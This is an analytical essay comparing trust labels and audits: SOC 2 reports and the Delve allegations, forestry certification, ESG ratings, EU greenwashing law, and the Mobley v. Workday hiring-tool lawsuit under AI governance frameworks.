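SOC 2 reports come in two types. Suppose a company's policy is to close an employee's account within a day of their departure. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses whether the company has a suitable procedure for this on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the procedure worked over a period of months, for example by choosing several people who left and checking when their accounts closed. Type II is therefore much stronger evidence, provided someone actually does the tests.

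The company describes its own systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must independently design the tests, record the results and write the opinion.

Dozens of software vendors now sell tools for collecting audit evidence. A tool that connects to a company's systems can save work by replacing dozens of screenshots. Most of the vendors are not CPA firms, so they refer clients to accountants who can sign the audit report. The accountants may then depend on the vendor for business, and the vendor has usually promised the client speed.

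The Journal of Accountancy published the warning about fast and easy reports in February 2026, before the allegations against Delve. One auditor said that some firms' reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". He worked for an established competitor of the cheap providers, so he had an interest in criticising them.

### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT students dropped out in 2023 to build Delve, which reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused the company of "fake compliance" (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The author claimed to work for one of Delve's clients and to have compared notes with others.

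The main evidence is a set of 575 files from a Google spreadsheet that Delve had allegedly left open to the public. According to DeepDelver, 494 of them were SOC 2 reports, mostly in draft, and 259 of those were Type II. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 files, and another, with a grammatical mistake, in 492. Many news reports have repeated the broader claim that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. The shared sentences suggest that the reports used the same template. They do not by themselves show fraud, because companies that use the same platform and adopt its standard policies may describe themselves in the same words.

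The passages that belong to the auditor are more incriminating. DeepDelver alleges that some drafts already contained test results and the auditor's final verdict before the client had added a signature or a description of the company. In all 259 Type II drafts, the same four controls had supposedly been impossible to test:

- **Security incidents:** none had occurred.
- **Changes in key staff:** none had occurred.
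- **Deletion of data when a customer leaves:** no customer had left.
- **Insurance against cyberattacks:** no attack had occurred. (An auditor can check that insurance exists without waiting for an attack.)

These findings are very unlikely to all be genuine. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95^259, or about one in 590,000. Some of the files were duplicates or tests, but even with 200 separate companies the chance would be about one in 28,500.

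DeepDelver argues that the draft conclusions were not placeholders for auditors to replace, because the final reports matched the drafts. For a company called Ziina, the only difference was reportedly the auditor's digital signature, and DeepDelver claims the same is true of the other clients. The main dispute is whether the auditors did independent work before signing, and their working papers would be the best way to settle it.

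DeepDelver also describes pre-written minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the client had done any work. DeepDelver acknowledges that the client knew the standard policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because rewriting them would have taken too long, and that it used the trust page to close deals.

### Delve's denial

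Delve replied that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve described the allegedly fabricated evidence as standard templates.

The auditors' responsibility for the opinions does not answer the main allegation, that Delve wrote what they signed. The point about templates is reasonable for policies and system descriptions but less convincing for test results, which should depend on what the auditor found.

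Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news service, summarised a TechCrunch report from early April on Delve's fuller response. Delve's executives called DeepDelver's material a mix of fabrication, selective screenshots and data taken out of context. They also promised to remove substandard audit firms from Delve's network and offered clients free new audits and security tests. The chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. By promising to remove those firms, Delve in effect admitted that some of the auditing was poor, but it did not admit to faking anything.

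By then Y Combinator had dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that technology firms were also distancing themselves from Delve and that some clients moved to rival platforms.

The AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state regulators, but it has little authority over a software company that is not a CPA firm. The vendor's clients could also face legal trouble if the allegations are true. A SOC 2 report is voluntary, but compliance with US law on health records and EU law on personal data is mandatory, and a worthless audit would not excuse a company that had broken those laws.

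### Better criteria, same paymaster

A stricter seal would have solved much of the problem at TRUSTe, which both wrote the rules and collected the fees. SOC 2 had already separated those roles. The AICPA set the standards, licensed accountants had to apply them, and independence rules prohibited anyone else from writing the conclusions. If DeepDelver is right, these safeguards failed because the accountants signed without checking.

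In both cases the company under examination paid for the result and mainly wanted to pass. Companies often need a SOC 2 report to win a contract, and Corporate Compliance Insights describes how buyers relax and move on once they have the report. A client that gets a clean report for little money and effort has little reason to complain. The client's customers are the ones who need a careful audit, but they don't choose the auditor.

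The confidentiality of SOC 2 reports made the alleged copying harder to notice. They are meant only for readers with sufficient knowledge of the company's systems, so each customer normally sees one company's version. A template can look sensible until someone compares it with another client's report, which the alleged leak made possible. Edelman, by contrast, could work from a public list of TRUSTe's members.

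AI certificates may have the same weakness. The business-profile site YesPress lists ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, among the frameworks that Delve offered to help with.

### Attempts to restore trust

Regulators made TRUSTe describe its checks honestly, but there is no evidence that sites with its seal became safer afterwards. Edelman had proposed stronger measures, including publishing consumers' complaints and holding certifiers liable for carelessly approving bad sites. Liability would have been a big change, because TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

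Auditors discipline their own profession through peer review. A reviewer examines an enrolled firm's work once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). That is a long interval for a firm that signs hundreds of SOC 2 reports. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the AICPA does not police its own mark.

The AICPA told peer reviewers in May 2026 that looking at a single SOC 2 file was often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, may now select about five SOC 2 engagements and compare them. If the reports, risk assessments and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. The firm might then have to change its quality controls or pay for an outside review of finished audits. From June, AICPA staff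 also planned to contact reviewers before the reviewers visited firms that do SOC 2 work.

This response suits the problem, since DeepDelver found the alleged copying by comparing reports. It depends on the firm being enrolled in peer review, though, and the AICPA acknowledges in its notice that some of the auditors may not have been. The AICPA is also piloting an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

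Customers can do some of the checking themselves. The Journal of Accountancy's February article advised companies to find out which CPA firm will do the work, how large it is and how it did in its last peer review. They should also ask how the auditor chooses samples, and whether the tests fit the system in question. A customer who receives a finished Type II report can turn to the test results and ask for the evidence behind two or three of them. Large buyers can insist on this before they sign a contract, but someone whose CV is in the vendor's database usually can't get the report.

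## Sustainability labels: forests, ratings and green claims

TRUSTe's stricter rival closed too early to show whether competition improves a label. In forestry, two rival labels have lasted about thirty years. Ratings of companies' sustainability and "green" claims on supermarket products are also decades old. In all three cases, private organisations have tried to define a public good, and each has developed differently.

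### Two definitions of a well-managed forest

In 1992 governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding treaty to protect forests. A year later, environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to define good forestry. Its members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes, so business members can't change the rules alone. On the European committee for AI standards, by contrast, the groups representing consumers, workers and the environment have no vote.

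The US industry's trade body, the American Forest & Paper Association, responded in 1994 with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). At first the two schemes differed in almost everything except their subject:

| | FSC in the mid-1990s | SFI in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Members from all three interests | The industry's association |
| Emphasis | Ecology, workers' rights and Indigenous peoples' rights as well as timber | Replanting, water, wildlife and the look of logged land |
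| Checker | An outside certifier that FSC had accredited | The company, which reported to the association |
| Consequence of a breach | Loss of the certificate | Possible loss of membership of the association |

SFI did have rules that an outsider could test. For instance, a company's clearcuts (areas where loggers remove nearly all the trees) could average no more than 120 acres. But because the limit applied only to the average, a company with ten clearcuts of 20 acres and one of 1,120 acres would meet it exactly.

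### Whether competition raised the standard

SFI soon became more like FSC. It offered outside audits from 1998, later separated from the trade association, and now divides its board equally among environmental, social and economic interests. Campaigners had pressed retailers to prefer FSC wood, and in 1999 Home Depot, the largest American seller of building materials, promised to favour certified timber, which gave SFI a commercial reason to look credible outside the industry.

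Overdevest's *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010) describes this as ratcheting, in which public comparisons between rival standards push the weaker one upwards. In *Governing through Markets* (2004), Cashore, Auld and Newsom write that industry schemes moved towards FSC, but FSC also made concessions to attract companies. For example, its "Mix" label can go on a product that combines certified and uncertified wood, as long as the uncertified wood doesn't come from the worst sources, such as illegal logging.

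So competition seems to have raised the industry's standard and loosened some of FSC's rules. It is harder to tell whether the two now demand equally good forestry, because a standard can become stricter in several ways. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore, 2020) separates the number of issues a standard covers from how specific its rules are and how much performance they require. SFI's biggest changes, outside audits and a mixed board, concern who checks and who decides, and even a much better audit can still apply the same limit on clearcuts.

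FSC's governance didn't prevent scandals either. Environmental campaigners accused the Austrian timber company Holzindustrie Schweighofer of buying illegally logged wood in Romania, and FSC cut its ties with the company in 2017. As with SOC 2 reports, outsiders raised concerns about a company that had already passed its audits. Forest owners also pay their own certifiers under both schemes. Greenpeace International, a founding member of FSC, left in 2018 because it thought FSC no longer protected forests consistently.

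Researchers have at least measured what happens in certified forests, which nobody has done for certified AI management. The results for FSC are mixed:

- **Mexico:** Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones before and after certification. They found no evidence that it reduced deforestation.
- **Indonesia:** Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) used a similar comparison and estimated that certification cut deforestation by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008.
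- **Central Africa:** Zwerts and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.3 million photographs from automatic cameras in 14 logging concessions. They found more large mammals, including forest elephants and gorillas, in the certified ones.

The African study didn't cover the concessions before certification, so the better companies may have been the ones that applied. Still, the finding is plausible, because FSC requires companies to control hunting, and closing old logging roads keeps hunters out. Comparable evidence on SFI is scarce, so we can't tell from the research which label does more for a forest.

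### Six raters, one company

Investors can buy ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance performance, to judge how sustainable it is. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six well-known agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, correlate at about 0.99.

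The agencies agreed most on the environment, with an average correlation of 0.53, and least on governance, at 0.30. That order is a little surprising, since a board's structure is easier to look up than a factory's effect on a river. The agencies evidently differ on what counts as good governance even when the facts are public.

Berg and his colleagues then worked out where the disagreement came from. They distinguished three sources:

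- **Scope:** one agency counts something that another ignores, such as lobbying.
- **Measurement:** two agencies assess the same thing with different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases that workers bring.
- **Weight:** two agencies differ on how much each topic should count.

To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weight, the researchers sorted all 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 categories and calculated each agency's score for each company in each category. They used regression to estimate the weights behind each overall rating, and could reproduce the ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy. For each pair of agencies, they isolated scope by looking at the categories that only one of the two used, and measurement by giving both agencies identical weights for the categories they shared. The remaining difference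 was due to weight.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement on average, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. When the researchers used a regression for the last step as well, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still played a small part. The split also depends on which indicators are put in the same category. A researcher who matched only identical indicators would find nothing in common between the agencies and attribute all the disagreement to scope. Data from 2017 gave similar results to data from 2014.

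### How the same headings can reverse a ranking

An example with two invented raters shows why measurement matters. Both rate firms on labour practices and climate, weighted equally, and they agree completely on climate. Rater A judges labour practices by staff turnover, which is low at firm X and high at firm Y. Rater B counts court cases, and firm X has many while firm Y has none.

| | Labour practices | Climate | Overall |
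|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A on firm X | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Rater A on firm Y | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Rater B on firm X | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Rater B on firm Y | 90 | 60 | 75 |

Rater A puts firm X ahead by 15 points, and rater B puts firm Y ahead by 35. Negotiating over the weights would hardly help, because rater B prefers firm Y whatever the weights. Rater A prefers firm X whenever labour practices count for more than 20%, so the two can agree on the order only by giving that disputed heading very little weight.

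The same applies to lists of trustworthy qualities for AI. The earlier table of vendor terms compared only headings, which corresponds to scope. Google, IBM and Deloitte could all adopt the same seven words and still measure fairness differently. Even within IBM's toolkit, a hiring tool can pass on the difference between men's and women's selection rates and fail on their ratio.

Some of the disagreement also has a less defensible source than the choice of indicators. Berg and colleagues found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. After they controlled for the company and the category, this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in scores. One possible cause is that an analyst who covers a whole company forms a general impression of it. Another is that some agencies mark a company down for every question it leaves unanswered,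 however well it performs.

Investors pay for ESG ratings, so the usual complaint about labels, that the examined company pays the examiner, doesn't apply. Rating agencies therefore have one less reason to flatter companies, but they still disagree with one another. This suggests that changing who pays AI auditors would not be enough on its own.

In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose having a regulator order all the agencies to use one method, because this would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could learn to manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. The option preferred in the 2022 study was to harmonise what companies disclose, so that raters at least start from the same facts. For AI, the same reasoning supports common templates for test results rather than a single official trust score. A buyer who cares mainly about disabled applicants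 and one who cares mainly about privacy could then reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data.

### TerraChoice and the green shelf

The term "greenwashing" dates from 1986, when the biologist Jay Westerveld criticised hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. As Seele and Schultz recount, the hotels' real aim was to cut their laundry bills. Twenty years later, the Canadian marketing firm TerraChoice tried to count misleading green claims. Its researchers recorded every environmental claim they found on products in large shops and checked each one against a list of "sins", such as vagueness, lack of proof and lying.

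| Year of survey | Products with green claims | Share with at least one "sin" |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,018 | All but one product |
| 2009 | 2,219 (US and Canada) | 98% |
| 2010 | 5,296 | About 95% |

Fewer than 1% of the claims in 2007 were false, though newspapers often took the figures to mean that almost every green product was a fraud. The most common sin that year was the "hidden trade-off", in which a claim is true but leaves out other effects. For example, paper may be sold as coming from a well-managed forest in a packet that doesn't mention the energy and chemicals used in the mill. Few products could avoid that sin without a long explanation on the packet.

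TerraChoice also had a commercial interest in certification, because it ran EcoLogo, a scheme that the Canadian government had founded. The second sin on its list was in effect making a claim without the kind of proof that a certifier provides. Its researchers chose the shops, wrote the criteria and applied them, but they didn't test whether shoppers were misled. The small improvement between 2007 and 2010 may be real, but the firm added a seventh sin, displaying a fake label, and surveyed different products each time.

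The surveys nonetheless provided terms for the problem and an estimate of its size, and later official figures also suggested it was common. *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, by the campaign group EEB, links to European Commission findings that over half of green claims in the EU are vague, misleading or unfounded. Almost half of the 230 ecolabels available there have very weak checks or none. The gap between "over half" and TerraChoice's 95% or more is another example of measurement divergence, since both looked at green claims on ordinary products but defined a bad claim differently.

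### The EU law that survived

The EU planned two laws on green claims. The first, Directive 2024/825, has applied since 27 September 2026. It bans generic claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly" unless the trader can show recognised excellent environmental performance. According to *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026), an airline may no longer advertise a carbon-neutral flight, and a cosmetics company needs evidence before it can call a sunscreen safe for coral reefs.

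The directive also bans sustainability labels unless a public authority set them up or they are based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, develop them with experts and stakeholders, and have a procedure for withdrawing the label. A third party independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner must monitor compliance. TRUSTe, which owned its seal and judged the applicants itself, would have failed the independence requirement. But the directive lets each private scheme choose its own requirements, so two labels with very different standards for a good forest can both be legal.

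Companies had more than two years to prepare, but many still had old packaging in their warehouses. *Umsetzung von EU-Regeln gegen Greenwashing* (2026) reports that Germany's governing coalition announced what it called a pragmatic solution for this stock just before the rules took effect. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on sale raises the same conflict between sparing companies waste and starting to protect people on the promised date.

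Consumer groups had already won some changes under older law. In November 2023 the consumer organisation BEUC complained about recyclability claims on bottled water from Coca-Cola, Nestlé and Danone. According to BEUC, all three have since agreed to change some of their practices, with Danone the last to do so. This was possible because the claims were specific, as in the case against TRUSTe, but it also required a well-organised complainant and years of waiting.

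### The EU law that didn't

The second law, the Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023, would have moved the check to before the sale. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, a company would have had to base each explicit claim on recognised scientific evidence and consider the product's whole life cycle. It would also have had to check whether the claim held for the whole product, whether the law already required the advertised benefit, and whether an improvement in one respect made another worse, which is TerraChoice's hidden trade-off. An accredited, independent body would have verified each claim before the company could use it, and national authorities would have assessed new private labels.

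Parliament backed the proposal in March 2024 by 467 votes to 65, with 74 abstentions. The Council wanted a simpler procedure for straightforward claims, without an outside verifier. Negotiators met in January and April 2025 and scheduled a third meeting for 23 June.

On the Friday before that meeting, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the Monday meeting never took place. The European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, had asked for the withdrawal in a letter two days before the announcement, calling the procedures "overly complex", according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025). Two groups further to the right had also written against the directive (Agence Europe's *European Commission announces that it intends to withdraw its proposal* lists all three).

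Fashion Dive reported that a Commission spokesperson said the directive went against the Commission's "simplification agenda" and would have added complexity for 30 million microenterprises. Sandro Gozi, one of Parliament's two negotiators, called such reasons "false excuses". Pioneers Post's *EU anti-greenwashing law torpedoed after Commission’s shock U-turn* (2025) reports that he thought Monday's meeting would have settled the microenterprise question. The original proposal had already exempted microenterprises from some requirements, which supports him. He also accused the Commission of taking instructions from the far right. The letters show pressure from the right but don't prove that this pressure decided the matter, since the largest group asked for the same thing.

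The proposal then stalled, and the Commission still listed it as pending in October 2025. On 4 November 2026 the Commission presented its work programme for 2027, and the Austrian business chamber WKÖ (2026) welcomed its decision to withdraw the directive for good. *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026) counts 18 withdrawn proposals and attributes several of the withdrawals to a failure to reach agreement. One of these proposals is on "environmental complaints", apparently a mistranslation of green claims. If so, the explanation is a little circular, since the Commission's own earlier announcement had caused the meeting where negotiators hoped to agree to be cancelled.

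Rainer Trefelik, who represents retailers at WKÖ, objected that some claims would have required a full life-cycle analysis, followed by fees and waiting times for the outside check. He predicted that companies would drop their claims or take products off the shelves. The law was meant to make companies drop claims they can't support, but a fixed fee also discourages honest small sellers. A €10,000 check would add one cent per bottle for a company selling a million bottles and €10 per bottle for one selling a thousand. In Spence's terms, the signal would then separate large sellers from small ones as well as honest sellers from dishonest ones. The EESC's *Withdrawal of the Green Claims Directive* adds that the methods for calculating an environmental footprint were themselves in dispute.

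The remaining law forbids unfounded claims, but there is no settled procedure for substantiating a claim. Companies will learn what counts as proof from regulators and courts, after they have made the claim. An AI company is in roughly the same position when it must reach "appropriate" accuracy before the EU has cited a standard on how to measure it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These histories suggest a sequence: labels multiply and confuse buyers, someone exposes the weak ones, the survivors borrow from each other, and lawmakers set limits. None of these steps is guaranteed. The forest schemes converged on procedure, but the 2008 US law against illegal timber left them to define "sustainable". ESG ratings stayed confusing long after researchers had exposed the disagreement among them. Regulation of green claims reached a legal ban but lost the planned system for checking claims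 in advance.

The EU legislated earlier for AI, passing its Act while most of the labels were new and before anyone had tested whether certificates change what systems do. The Act is in a stronger position than the Green Claims Directive was, because the Commission could abandon that proposal on its own authority but needed Parliament and the national governments to postpone the adopted Act. However, the Act has had to wait for the kind of standards that forestry had years to argue about in practice.

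*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) compares greenwashing with "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI. One of Elsayed's categories is an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, which she pairs with a sustainability pledge that doesn't change a company's practices. In her view, both work because outsiders find the claims hard to verify. Her paper is conceptual and has no data on how often either happens. The two kinds of claim also differ in important ways, even though both are hard to verify.

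Forests are easier to audit than AI systems. An auditor can walk through a forest and see the stumps, satellites can photograph clearcuts, and a forest changes little from month to month. Seele and Schultz warned that AI systems can change overnight. Their harms are also less visible. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool has no way of knowing that it also rejected many similar people.

Forests are harder to inspect than this suggests. The buyer of a labelled sheet of paper never sees the trees, and a species can take decades to disappear after the loggers leave. Nobody can log the same forest twice to see what a different rule would have done, but a researcher can send a hiring tool the same CV a thousand times with only the name changed, and repeat the test after every update. The tool can also keep a record of each decision. But the researcher needs permission to run the test and see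 the records, and so far the vendor usually decides whether to give it.

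## One hiring tool under every framework: Workday

Workday is an American company whose software helps employers manage their staff and sort job applications. It has its own responsible-AI framework, and two outside firms have endorsed the way it manages AI. It is also the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California in which job applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate against them. As part of the case, the applicants have sought test results and records that outsiders rarely see.

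### Workday's framework and endorsements

Workday assigns each AI feature to a risk tier, according to its *Responsible AI Practices*. The tier depends partly on whether the feature makes predictions about individual workers and could affect their economic opportunities, so a tool that scores applicants should rank near the top. Features in higher tiers must follow more rules, and staff review each use at least twice, during development and before release.

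The fairness rule requires developers to test the feature for bias and document what they found and how they dealt with it. They may use synthetic data or aggregated samples of the feature's output. Customers get a summary in a fact sheet. Workday's public description doesn't state a maximum allowed difference between groups. A test on made-up CVs can show whether changing a name changes a tool's output, but not how many real women the tool advances at a particular employer. To find that out, the employer has to export and test its own data, which Workday says its features should allow.

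In June 2025, Workday (2025) announced that the certifier Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001 and that the security firm Coalfire had attested that it was aligned with NIST's framework. In the press release, Workday wrongly called the ISO certificate an "accreditation" and said that obtaining it "directly addresses any concerns" about how the company handles risks to human rights and safety, which is more than a certificate for a management system can do. Workday added in a blog post that the evaluations validated its commitment to the highest standards of responsible AI, "including fairness testing". Neither announcement includes a test result or the tolerances that Coalfire applied.

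Workday also supplied technical expertise while NIST was writing its framework, and became NIST's first case study of a company that had adopted it.

### The applicants' case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring tools and was rejected every time, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), an article from Dayton's BIN 1340 that draws on a Reuters report. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had read the application. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race even if he never stated it.

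The main claim is disparate impact, which means that an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. Judge Rita Lin allowed that claim to proceed but rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate.

One of the disputed tools is Candidate Skills Match. It extracts the skills in a job posting, compares them with the skills in an application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Employers can switch the tool off.

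In that order, Lin let applicants aged 40 and over who had applied since September 2020 join the age claim. At this stage they needed only plausible allegations. Workday had argued that it makes no employment recommendations, so nobody could have been denied one. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Workday's public statement had helped the applicants, although it came from the company's marketing and not from its responsible-AI rules.

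Workday lost several more rulings in 2026. In March, Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Workday had argued that Congress once considered an amendment allowing applicants to bring these claims and didn't pass it, but courts had accepted such claims for years. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

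The June ruling matters most for determining who is accountable to whom. Lin allowed claims under California law because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor can be directly liable under that law for what it does on an employer's behalf, so the applicant doesn't have to establish the employer's liability first. NIST's "joint responsibility" leaves unclear whom the applicant should approach, but under California law it may be the vendor if the allegations prove true.

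The federal government has lost interest in this kind of claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance that it later deleted. The law firm Maynard Nexsen attributes the wider policy shift to the change of administration. Mobley's lawsuit continued because a private plaintiff doesn't need a regulator's permission.

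### Workday's defence

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed tools, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. None of the arguments Bot Mutiny describes relies on the ISO certificate or the NIST attestation, which came almost five years after the disputed period began.

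Workday points out that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If applicants do equally badly without the feature, it may not be the cause.

Most applicants are rejected or hear nothing. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and 27 million job offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. That rate also weakens Mobley's own story as evidence. About one in 2,700 people with an average chance each time would fail 100 times in a row, so among many thousands of persistent applicants, this will happen to some without any bias. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced, with the tool and without it. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't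 include it.

Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### Bias tests under legal privilege

The plaintiffs had sought better evidence in Workday's bias-testing data, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data and that the tests' overall purpose was legal advice, not business. It also had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that Workday had advertised its bias testing in a fact sheet, but Beeler held that Workday had not given up the privilege by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit.

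She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the plaintiffs had to ask the employers. Some of the outside parties they asked sent them back to Workday. The plaintiffs did win one request. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, and Beeler ordered it to produce its equal-opportunity reports and other documents on that workforce.

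The ruling seems at odds with Workday's framework, which treats fairness testing as a routine part of building a product. The public documents don't show whether the lawyers' tests were separate from the engineers' tests. Either way, a vendor can test for bias as every framework recommends, tell customers that it tests, and withhold the results from applicants.

Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend for this reason that lawyers direct bias testing. There is a respectable argument for allowing this, because a company that looks for problems may find some, as Bussing points out, and would probably look less often if every bad result went straight to the people suing it. But a forum needs to see a test to judge it. Vendors that sell in the EU may also find the privilege harder to claim in future, because Beeler relied partly on no regulator having received the data,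 and the AI Act lets regulators demand a provider's documents.

### An invented tool with a ratio of 0.70

The tool and figures in this example are invented, not evidence about Workday. A vendor sells software that decides which applicants go forward to a recruiter. In a trial, it advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's rate is 0.70 of the men's. That is below the US four-fifths guideline of 0.80, which the tool would have met by advancing 240 women.

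Chance is a poor explanation for this result. If the tool were equally likely to advance men and women, a gap of nine points or more would appear about once in 250,000 trials of this size. With only ten men and ten women, advancing three men and two women would give an even lower ratio, 0.67, but chance could easily produce that gap.

Under federal sex discrimination law, a real gap can still be lawful if the employer shows that the criterion producing it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The vendor can't add points to women's scores, because US law forbids adjusting the results of employment tests by sex. The vendor would have to find the criterion behind the gap, perhaps a penalty for career breaks, and either drop it or show that it predicts performance.

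| Framework | Duty at this point | Evidence required | Checker | Remedy for a woman the tool rejected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical vendor framework | Examine the gap and deal with it as the vendor sees fit | Internal test results | The vendor's own reviewers | A feedback channel, if there is one | None, unless the vendor imposes one |
| NIST | Document the gap, then reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the risk | Test data, metrics, risk tolerance and remaining risk | Assessors the vendor chooses | A way to report problems and appeal, if the vendor adopts that part | None |
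| ISO/IEC 42001 | Compare the gap with the vendor's own criteria, then treat the risk or have management accept it | Risk and impact assessments, test records | A certifier that the vendor pays | A way to report harm, if the vendor includes that control | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Look for bias in the data, correct it, and reduce risk to an acceptable level | Technical documentation, logs, declaration of conformity | The vendor before sale, a national regulator afterwards | A complaint to the regulator and an explanation from the employer | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

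None of these frameworks contains the number 0.80. If the vendor sets its own minimum at 0.65, the tool passes, and the vendor can describe itself as aligned with NIST and keep its ISO certificate. Even with a minimum of 0.80, the vendor could record the failure, accept the risk, and keep both the NIST claim and the certificate. The nine-point gap would also fall within the ten-point limit in IBM's old demonstration.

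Under the AI Act, an outside regulator can overrule the vendor's limit. The regulator would have to show that the vendor's measures were not "appropriate", which is harder than showing that the tool breached a numerical limit, but it could also consider whether the tool breaks discrimination law. The Act also requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. Without that notice, the rejected woman would have no reason to suspect that software was involved.

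She needs discrimination law to get compensation, in both Europe and the United States. Those laws are decades older than any of the frameworks, and Mobley's case depends on them.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

A vendor can usually break its own AI principles without breaking the law, but it takes a legal risk if it makes specific false claims to others.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims whether or not the company meant to deceive. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. The settlement prohibits such claims unless reliable testing supports them, but includes no fine. In 2025 the agency took action against Workado, a company unrelated to Workday, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According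 to the agency, the detector's accuracy was 53% in independent testing on general text.

The invented vendor would be in legal trouble if it advertised its tool as "free of gender bias", because its own trial contradicts the claim. "Tested for bias" is literally true, though it could mislead a buyer who assumed the tool had passed. "Committed to fairness" is almost impossible to disprove. Vendors therefore have a legal reason to stay vague, as TRUSTe's case suggested. A rejected applicant cannot sue under the FTC's statute herself, but she can complain to the agency and hope it takes up the case.

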